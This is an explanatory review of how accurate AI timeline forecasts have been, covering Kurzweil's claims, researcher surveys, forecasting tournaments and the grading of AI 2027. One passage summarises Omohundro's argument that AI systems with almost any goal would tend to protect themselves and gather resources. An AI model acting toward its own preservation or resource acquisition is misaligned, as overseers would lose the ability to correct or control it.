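Dated predictions about AI began with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name. Its organisers thought that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues judged that this should have seemed credible, because the organisers had built real systems, broken the problem into parts and discussed known difficulties. By the same standards, Dreyfus should have seemed much less credible, since he was an outsider contradicting the experts. Yet he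 was closer to the truth, which suggests that an observer in 1965 had no reliable way to tell which prediction to believe.

Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* provided the only large set of checkable claims. Armstrong and colleagues split its predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to mark them, counting anything that came true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 judgements:

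| Verdict | Judgements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |
| Could not decide | 58 | 11% |

About 43 per cent of the judgements were favourable, which is respectable for detailed claims made ten years ahead. In his own reviews, Kurzweil scored himself 102 out of 108 (94 per cent) and 127 out of 147 (86 per cent). Like Simon, he rated his own predictions far more favourably than outsiders did. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his method of extending trends in computing deserved more trust than his personal judgement.

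The other two cases include no predicted dates. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program could behave exactly like a person without understanding anything. His argument puts no limit on what programs can do. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and gather resources. Armstrong and colleagues accepted that this could happen, but thought Omohundro needed further assumptions to show it was likely.

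One reader of Armstrong's post objected that the paper included Dreyfus because he had been partly right, and would have left him out if he had been wrong. This is a good objection, because there may be dozens of forgotten outsiders for every one whose unpopular view was later vindicated. The comparison with Dartmouth is therefore weak evidence about whether outsiders usually predict better than experts.

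### Whose predictions survive

The larger collection has the same problem, though less obviously. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from a version of the dataset and found that 46 came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. He found only three forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all of which extrapolated from trends in computer power. He thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about useful expert systems. The popular idea that experts have promised human-level AI in 20 years ever since the 1950s therefore lacks support for about two decades in the middle of that period.

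Most early papers on AI gave no date. Researchers who expected slow progress had little reason to write about it, and journalists had little reason to quote them. Suppose, for example, that a third of researchers expect human-level AI in 20 years, a third in 40 and a third in 80, and that their chances of publishing those views are 60, 30 and 15 per cent respectively. The median forecast among all the researchers is 40 years, but about 57 per cent of the published predictions will be for 20 years, so anyone who reads only those will conclude that the typical expert expects human-level AI in 20 years.

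Optimists are also more likely to enter the field. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) gives rough guesses for both effects. It suggests that public statements put the median date less than ten years earlier than surveys do, and that choosing predictors from an optimistic group shifts it by around two decades. Armstrong's regrouped figures fit the second effect, since people who had committed their careers to AGI gave some of the earliest dates.

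Two people who name the same year may be predicting different things. When Alexander Kruel interviewed researchers about machines roughly as good as people, Pei Wang took this to mean a system that follows the same principles as the human mind, though not necessarily with the same abilities. Nils Nilsson took it to mean a system that could do about 80 per cent of human jobs. Armstrong's method gives each of them one date on the same scale.

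Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a 2019 study by Muehlhauser, found similar problems with long-range forecasts generally. Many were too vague to score, and few gave a probability. Without probabilities, it is hard to tell a careless forecaster from a careful one who was unlucky. Someone who gives an event a 30 per cent chance by 1980 has not made a mistake if it doesn't happen.

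This leaves few predictions with clear terms, a stated wait and a known result:

| Prediction | Stated wait | Actual wait | Actual divided by stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, imitation of a person, 1950 | 50 years | 74 years | 1.5 |
| Simon and Newell, chess, 1957 | 10 years | 40 years | 4 |
| Hut, Go, 1997 | 100 years | 19 years | 0.2 |

We cannot derive a general correction for today's forecasts from three famous cases. For example, someone who multiplied every time estimate by four because of the chess prediction would have expected computers to win at Go around the year 2400.

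## Surveys of AI researchers

Published predictions come only from people who chose to make them, while surveys also reach the many AI researchers who would never have volunteered one. During the AI winters, the field had a reputation for overpromising, and according to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), academic researchers afterwards preferred rigorous results to predictions.

### A poll from 1972

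Donald Michie headed the Edinburgh laboratory that the Lighthill report was meant to help close. His *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973) gave the results of a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. They estimated how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at the level of an adult human.

AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that the answers split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) counts 63 answers, with a median of 50 years. Almost three-quarters of the respondents chose 50 years or more. Most later surveys that Grace knew of had a median of 30 to 40 years.

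This poll is good evidence against the claim that the whole field expected human-level AI soon. The dataset behind the 95 dated predictions, whose labels Armstrong and Sotala misread, lists the entire poll as one prediction, then accidentally lists it again under other authors' names. It contains only 11 other predictions from before 1980. The 63 scientists polled, most of whom did not expect human-level AI soon, therefore count about as much in the dataset as one or two famous optimists.

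The poll seems to have offered only five possible answers, so someone who expected to wait 35 years may have rounded up to 50. Nobody knows how the organisers chose the 67 scientists, or whether Michie was an organiser. By 1972 researchers had seen several bold forecasts fail, so the poll cannot show what they believed in 1957.

The median date was 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Few people would say that ChatGPT had the general intelligence of an adult, so the median answer was probably too early. But even if a system with that level of intelligence takes until 2042 to arrive, the wait will be 1.4 times as long as predicted, compared with four times for Simon and Newell's chess prediction.

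### Four waves since 2016

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals four times. The main question is about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is very demanding because it includes tasks such as surgery and plumbing. AI Impacts asks respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption and to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them that way.

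| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 18 |

The date given for the 2022 survey comes from AI Impacts' first summary, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* Later publications, including the 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, give 2060.

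The report on the latest wave, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at any of six venues. It got 2,052 replies, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

The last column shows that researchers' expected wait for human-level AI fell by 27 years over an eight-year period, so they have not always said it was the same distance away. The largest drop came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT between them. AI Impacts also widened its sample from two venues to six in 2023, which may account for some of the change. It used the same six in 2024, so the wider sample does not explain the last change in the forecast, from 2047 to 2042.

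If the obstacle argument is right, breakthroughs will come later than people expect. But between 2016 and 2024, these researchers moved their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence earlier three times. Three moves in the same direction are only weak evidence of a bias, because if each move had been equally likely to go either way, there would still have been a one in four chance that all three matched.

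### How many answers become one date

AI Impacts asks for forecasts in two ways, so the dates in the table are not simple averages. Some respondents name the years by which they see a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence. Others are given a few fixed dates, such as 10 and 20 years ahead, and estimate the chance for each. AI Impacts uses both versions because people given fixed dates tend to expect a longer wait.

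Each person's answers provide three points on a curve that rises from 0 towards 100 per cent as the years pass. AI Impacts fills in the rest of the curve with a gamma distribution, a standard formula for waiting times. If Fᵢ(t) is the chance that person i gives for year t, the combined curve for n people is:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date is the year when F(t) reaches 50 per cent.

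Suppose three researchers see an even chance by 2030, 2040 and 2100, and their curves give chances of 90, 50 and 5 per cent by 2040. The average chance is 48 per cent, so the headline date falls just after 2040. Averaging the three years would give 2057. Averaging the chances also limits the influence of extreme answers. If the third researcher switched from 2100 to 3000, the average of the years would jump to 2357, but the average chance by 2040 would fall only to 47 per cent.

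The combined curve doesn't show how much respondents disagree. In the 2023 survey it reached 10 per cent in 2027, which could mean that everyone saw a 10 per cent chance, or that a tenth of respondents were certain and the rest saw no chance. Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* His chart shades the band containing the middle half of the individual curves, so readers can see the disagreement as well as the average.

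### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts asks some respondents about high-level machine intelligence and others about the full automation of labour, which means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation consists of tasks. Once machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. The answers differ by decades:

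| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In *AI Impacts Survey*, Mowshowitz asks whether respondents really imagine machines that do everything better than people and then go unused for generations. He quotes the survey's authors, who were also puzzled by the gap. According to Portfolio, they still had no clear explanation for it in 2024, though differences in definition and wording may contribute.

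The order of the questions may be part of the reason. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and name one they expect to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is hard to automate will probably choose a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general.

The 56-year gap in the latest survey is about three times the 19 years that the task date moved between 2016 and 2024. A headline such as "researchers expect human-level AI by 2042" therefore depends heavily on which question the writer picked. To address this, Adamczewski merged the two sets of answers into a single estimate.

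Changes in the forecasts over time are more informative than any single date, because the wording of the questions stayed nearly the same. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for occupations moved 26 years later while the one for tasks moved two years earlier, so the direction of the trend depended on the question. Both dates have moved much earlier since 2022.

### Forecasts that have come due

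Nobody can check a forecast for 2042 yet, but the surveys also ask about narrower tasks. The paper on the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, gives the year by which the median researcher saw an even chance of each. Six of those tasks have fairly clear outcomes:

| Task in the 2016 survey | Even chance by | What happened | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | A program beat leading professionals in 2019 | 1 year too late |
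| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex did so in 2021 | 3 years too late |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets a good grade | 2026 | GPT-4 could do so in 2023 | 3 years too late |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | DeepSeek reported a winning score in 2025 | 25 years too late |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | People were still well ahead in 2021 | At least 2 years too early |
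| Fold laundry as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Robots were still slower in 2024 | At least 2 years too early |

The Putnam forecast was by far the least accurate. DeepSeek said that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. The model used far more computation than an ordinary query and did not take the exam under the same conditions as the students, but even with a generous allowance for these differences, the forecast would still be off by decades.

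Four of the six forecasts were too late, but this makes the researchers look more pessimistic than they were. We can already check the Putnam forecast, which was for 2050, only because the event came early. If the forecast had been too optimistic, we could not check it yet.

Five of the six tasks have forecast dates up to 2026, which makes them a fairer test. Machines did three of the five by the forecast year. This is close to what a good forecaster would achieve, because an even-chance forecast should come true by its date about half the time. Five tasks picked for their clear outcomes cannot prove that the researchers were good forecasters, but the results show no sign of the early pioneers' overoptimism.

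The errors also fit Moravec's paradox. Writing and mathematics came sooner than researchers expected, and handling clothes took longer. Angry Birds is played on a screen, but players must judge how objects will topple and fall. Applying the same correction to every date would improve some forecasts and make others worse.

Some forecasts from the 2023 survey can now be checked as well. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could download a large language model and fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose) without help. In December 2025 the AI company Hugging Face demonstrated Claude doing this on request. Respondents gave similar odds for building a payment-processing website from scratch and for composing a song that listeners could not tell from a popular musician's new work.

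### Who did not answer

About nine in ten of the people invited to take part in Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) did not do so. This could bias the results if their views differ from those of the people who replied. A commenter on the survey argued that researchers with little interest in AI risk might never have opened it and would have answered differently.

Nonresponse could bias the average substantially. Suppose the tenth who replied gave an average chance of 50 per cent by 2042, and the other nine-tenths would have given an average of 30 per cent. The average for everyone would be 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 30, or 32 per cent. Inviting more people would not fix this, because a larger sample with the same response rate would have the same bias.

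In the journal paper on AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, Korzekwa and co-authors found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes a badly unbalanced sample less likely, but researchers with stronger views about AI may still be more willing to respond than others with the same job and publication record.

The choice of whom to invite may be a bigger problem than the refusals. AI Impacts draws its names from conferences where leading AI companies now publish less, so their researchers are probably underrepresented in the sample. These researchers see unreleased systems, and the heads of their companies expect faster progress than most experts do. Leaving them out would make the forecast dates too late. But optimists are more likely to choose a career in AI, which would make the dates too early. Nobody has measured either bias well enough to say which is larger.

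### Forecasts older than today's systems

AI Impacts published the latest answers 21 months after collecting them in December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 was new and DeepSeek had not yet published its work on reinforcement learning. The longest time horizons have since grown more than tenfold. The forecast date moved five years earlier, to 2042, in the 14 months between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, so a survey today could easily give a date well before that.

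A small poll from October 2026 suggests the same trend. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 22 per cent said it already existed, 24 per cent expected it within two years and 19 per cent in three to five years. This definition requires much less than doing every task better and more cheaply than people, so the difference from 2042 does not measure how far opinion has moved.

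The Cybernews poll also asked whether AGI would need a fundamental discovery, and 52 per cent said yes. Forty-four per cent expected AGI within five years, and 78 per cent thought it did not exist yet. If nobody who thought AGI existed also said it still needed a discovery, at least 18 per cent must have thought AGI needed a discovery and expected it within five years. Those researchers accept the obstacle argument's claim that a serious technical obstacle remains, but they expect someone to overcome it by 2031 rather than after a long delay.

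### Whether building AI helps people date it

Researchers know better than outsiders which failures of present systems are likely to be fixed. This knowledge should help them forecast the next few years, and the milestones due by 2026 fit that expectation. Over several decades, when a milestone arrives depends more on how much companies invest, how fast chips improve and when someone comes up with a missing idea. Designing neural networks gives researchers little training in predicting any of these.

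The gap between the dates given for tasks and for occupations is the strongest reason to doubt these forecasts. If most researchers had worked out in detail how automation would proceed, two groups of them would not give dates 56 years apart for nearly the same event. It seems more likely that many respondents form an opinion when they read the question and are influenced by its wording. Panels that forecast repeatedly, like the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, make it possible to score experts' short-range forecasts against those of people who have never built an AI system.

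## Forecasting tournaments and scored forecasts

In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for events with deadlines, and the organisers score them afterwards, often with prize money at stake. Most people who answer a survey never find out how accurate they were. Several tournaments since 2021 have included questions about AI, and they offer the most direct test of whether advances come later than people expect, at least over a few years.

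### Scoring a probability

The usual score for a yes-or-no question is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It equals (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | (1 − 0.02)² = 0.96 | 0.0004 |
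| 9% | (1 − 0.09)² = 0.83 | 0.008 |
| 50% | (1 − 0.50)² = 0.25 | 0.25 |

Answering 50 per cent to every question guarantees a score of 0.25, so anyone with a higher average would have done better by doing so.

The formula also rewards honesty. Suppose someone believes an event has probability p but announces f. The score they should expect is:

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on f, and it is zero when f equals p. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30 per cent can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 30 per cent, but a worse score of 0.25 by reporting 10 per cent. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

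One bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because an event with a 2 per cent chance should happen about once in fifty tries. With many forecasts, scorers can check calibration by seeing whether events given a 2 per cent chance happen about 2 per cent of the time. When the answer is a number, such as a benchmark score, forecasters usually give a range. If they are 80 per cent confident in each range, about 80 per cent of the ranges should contain the answer.

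### The 2021 benchmark forecasts

In August 2021 a research group at Berkeley began a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first forecasts with the results.

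| Benchmark | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 44% | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | – | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| CIFAR-10 under attack (images) | – | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

Participants had considered both language-model results extremely unlikely. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. The group gave about a one in four chance that the 2026 score would be higher than the one AI went on to reach in 2022.

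The MATH forecast of 12.7 per cent was far too low only because Google released a result of 50.3 per cent, from a model called Minerva, on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7 per cent, so the forecast would have been too high if Google had waited another day. The forecasters' mistake was to give a sudden jump almost no chance. One reader of Steinhardt's post cited the precedent of LAMBADA, an older language benchmark on which scores had risen from 7.3 to 49 per cent within a year of its release.

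Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which may have made the forecasts look more confident than the forecasters were. Eli Lifland, a participant, thought there was perhaps a 40 per cent chance that, without the limit, his range for MMLU would have included the result. He was fairly sure that the MATH result would still have fallen outside his range.

Forecasters were too optimistic about only one of the four benchmarks, image recognition under attack, which tests resistance to adversarial examples. It was also the only one that measured a known, stubborn problem, so the result fits the obstacle argument.

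In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for the next round. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, found that he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH, where the best score reached 69.6 per cent, and slightly underestimated it on MMLU. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, was slightly more accurate than his. Hypermind's forecast was good on MATH, but its median of 72.5 per cent for MMLU was far too low. Some of that error came from overlooking available research, since Steinhardt had calculated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2 per cent.

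One participant skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score months before the public did. When companies keep results secret, a forecast may be wrong about something that has already happened.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. They worked in teams and could earn rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

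The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions. "Domain experts" are people who specialise in the question's subject.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
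| QuALITY score (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the olympiad question, these probabilities would earn Brier scores of about 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. Both scores are poor, and the gap between them looks modest even though the experts had considered the event almost four times as likely. A logarithmic rule, which scores a forecast probability f as −ln(f) when the event happens, separates the groups more clearly, with 3.8 for the superforecasters and 2.5 for the experts.

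The superforecasters' first-round forecasts for MATH were especially poor. They gave only a 5 per cent chance of a score above 55 per cent in 2024, because they had not taken account of Minerva. They raised their forecasts sharply in the final round, but these were still lower than the experts' forecasts.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the best and worst groups of tournament participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Members of the public did much worse. Individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas benefited from questions about rare events that did not happen and quantities that moved slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was far more accurate than individual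 forecasts, but no better than the formula that extended the trend.

The success of trend extrapolation is some evidence that AI will keep improving. It does not show that adding researchers will make AI improve faster, because past trends already include the effect of past growth in the number of researchers.

The participants were too cautious about AI but too hopeful about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 32 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

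Some teams explicitly used the obstacle argument. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI dates with the institute, quotes a team that contrasted recent language models with about 75 years of optimistic predictions that had not allowed for challenges. Other forecasters thought that human-level AI would need a fundamental breakthrough. These arguments concerned dates well beyond 2025, so the early results cannot refute them. But the superforecasters, who expected advanced AI later than the experts did, did worse on the four AI questions. Their median date for a system that could pass a two-hour Turing test and three other tests was 2060, compared with 2046 among experts.

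### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did better on a later set of benchmarks. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 respondents that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the year-end results. The bracketed starting values in the table include results from o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

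| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
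| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top US problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was less precise than it looks because two errors largely cancelled out. People who answered before the o3 announcement gave a median about 30 per cent below the eventual score, while those who answered afterwards were about 10 per cent too high. On Cybench, some forecasters expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because these might attract scrutiny, so they may have misjudged what companies would publish rather than what the technology could do.

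Revenue was the largest surprise. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and Epoch AI puts the correct total for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters had in mind a tripling at most, which would have given only $19.2 billion even from the correct figure. Of the ranges that people gave with 80 per cent confidence, 87 per cent contained the SWE-bench Verified result, 70 per cent contained the Cybench result and only 58 per cent contained the actual revenue.

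The survey also included yes-or-no questions about how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its models. The median forecaster gave a 60 per cent chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 30 per cent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 65 per cent for autonomy. All three ratings rose, which gives Brier scores of 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. The average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50 per cent to every question. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, and the outcomes depended partly on how OpenAI applied its rules.

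The respondents came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their forecasts were within about ten points or very close on three of the five benchmarks, and too low on the other two. If benchmark progress had been disappointing, this group should have overestimated it badly.

A forecaster on the blog Planned Obsolescence had a similar experience the next year. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes how the forecaster predicted in mid-January what METR's 50 per cent time horizon would be for the whole of 2026, and concluded by early March that the prediction was clearly too low.

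### Repeated forecasts of general AI

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, can show how people change their minds, which a single tournament cannot. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it, surveying a panel of experts, along with superforecasters, every month. The panel stays largely the same, so a change in the median forecast is more likely to reflect changed opinions than different respondents. LEAP's topics include scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, and METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success. The institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

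The panel's long-range forecasts are much more cautious than those in AI Digest's survey. In spring 2026 the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. LEAP's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' date for advanced AI was 14 years later than experts'. The tournament used a different definition, so its dates are not comparable with LEAP's, but superforecasters no longer give later dates than experts.

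LEAP also shows how easily readers can mistake other numbers for probabilities. For one question, panellists predicted what share of other panellists would choose each of several AI progress scenarios as the best match for events. The first report presented these shares as the scenarios' probabilities. A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected that a predicted vote share is not a probability, and the institute corrected the wording. The difference can be large. If a forecaster expects a candidate to get 55 per cent of the vote, with a standard error of three points, the candidate's chance of getting a majority is about 95 per cent.

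Metaculus users have been forecasting when general AI will arrive for years. The site has one question about a "weakly general" system and another with harder conditions, including the ability to assemble a model car with robotic equipment.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI, harder conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

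The forecast date for the harder question moved about eight years earlier in less than four years. According to a team's notes that Hadshar quotes, it had already moved about 15 years earlier over a few months in 2022. The date for weakly general AI was in 2028 in both snapshots. If forecasters had kept postponing AI as new obstacles appeared, this date should have slipped into the 2030s. However, two snapshots miss any swings in between, and neither question has resolved, so we can't yet tell whether forecasters were right to become more optimistic.

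### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, tells a detailed story of progress at a fictional company, whereas most forecasters answer separate questions. In the story, AI takes over programming early in 2027 and becomes far more capable than people by the end of that year. This was faster than the project's median expectation, so the dates were not simply its best guess.

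In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that overall progress was about 65 per cent as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, a milestone the scenario placed in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take 32 months and arrive in December 2027. The project expected a further delay because it thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.

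Some of the individual predictions were much more accurate than others. *AI 2027* predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the graders counted a rise to only 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

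The overall grade depends heavily on how the results are combined. Averaging the predictions within each category and then combining the categories gave 58 to 66 per cent. Combining the 15 individual predictions directly gave a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent. The paper favours the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. This choice is reasonable, but it changes the grade by up to 26 percentage points.

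Some of the individual grades depend on similar choices. METR's 80 per cent time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the AI Futures Project's central model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in its originally published graph, which contained an error. The AI Futures Project also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. It still thought AI helped more by the end of the year, but the lower starting point put the later figure well behind the forecast. In a discussion of the grading, it acknowledged that this arguably made the grade too harsh.

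AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate in August to between 70 and 90 per cent, and one author used about 75 per cent. Progress may have caught up somewhat, but the project had also dropped some older predictions, including the poor SWE-bench one, so the change from 65 to 75 per cent does not measure an acceleration. The project's largest error was about public attention to AI. It also found no sign that China had brought its AI projects together as the story described. In November it published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

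*Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review of the scenario, is more favourable about software. It credits Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82 per cent on SWE-bench Verified in September 2025 and concludes that the prediction came true about a month late and three points short. Epoch AI's best score for the whole year is only 80.9 per cent, so the two sources evidently counted different kinds of test run. The prediction can look a month late or much further behind, depending on which runs are counted.

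Even honest authors have more room for choices like these when they grade their own work. They know which method would make them look better and can revise a definition or drop a question after seeing the result. The AI Futures Project reduces this problem by publishing its calculations, and its headline figure in February was lower than the main alternatives. Lifland, who decided the answers for AI Digest's survey, kept his own forecasts anonymous on its leaderboard, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026). Simon and Kurzweil, by contrast, graded themselves generously.

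The annual State of AI Report also grades its own predictions. Of the 59 it has made since 2018, it counts 31 as hits, eight as partial hits and 20 as misses. Counting only full hits, the success rate is 53 per cent, but without probabilities nobody can say whether that is good. It would be poor for safe predictions but could be very good for unlikely ones.

### Benchmarks too slow, deployment too fast?

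These exercises seem to suggest that people underestimate how quickly benchmark scores rise and overestimate how quickly AI changes the world. The first claim has good support. Results were ahead of the forecast in 11 of 13 cases, counting the four forecasts for June 2022, the four AI outcomes from the 2022 tournament and the five benchmark forecasts for 2025. If each case had been an independent coin toss, the chance of at least 11 would be about 1 per cent.

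But the 13 questions are not independent. MATH and MMLU each appear twice, and one good model can raise the scores on many benchmarks at once. In 2023, for example, GPT-4 set the MMLU record, and a specially trained version of it set the MATH record. A forecaster who failed to expect GPT-4 would have missed on both because of one mistake.

Under a standard formula, n results with an average correlation of r with one another provide about as much information about the average error as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent results. For 13 results with a correlation of 0.5, this is 13/7, or slightly less than two. The true correlation is unknown, but the 1 per cent figure clearly overstates the evidence. If each of the three exercises is treated as one result, the chance that all three would lean towards underestimating progress is one in eight.

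Forecasting errors were also smaller in 2025, when the largest miss on a percentage benchmark was 20 points, compared with 38 points for the 2022 MATH score. People who followed AI closely may have learned from the earlier surprises. But the 2025 respondents were unusually optimistic about AI, so their better results do not show that forecasters in general improved. Forecasters clearly overestimated progress in two cases, adversarial images and SWE-bench Verified, so benchmark forecasts are not always too slow.

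The claim about deployment has much weaker support:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined revenue of three AI companies, 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| OpenAI revenue in *AI 2027* | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly too slow |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Too fast |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Too fast |
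| Speed-up of AI research in *AI 2027* | On the scenario's schedule | Behind schedule | Too fast |

Musk's forecast about robotaxis and Hinton's about radiologists would be two more cases on the "too fast" side, but both became well known partly because they failed. Revenue is the measure most closely tied to AI use, and it grew faster than forecasters expected in both comparisons. Public worry and company valuations are at best indirect measures of deployment.

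Perhaps people can buy AI faster than they can reorganise their work around it. That would explain why revenue exceeded the forecasts while the effect on research fell short of them, but five measures are too few to establish this. Forecasts of broader transformation, such as AI replacing most human work or causing extraordinary economic growth, mostly have deadlines decades away, so nobody can yet say in which direction they err.

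This evidence is mixed for the obstacle argument, which claims that advances come later than expected. That claim was wrong for most of the tests of AI ability since 2021. But the forecasts all cover a period of rapid growth in investment, and most looked ahead three years or less, which is too short to reveal an obstacle that takes a decade to become apparent.

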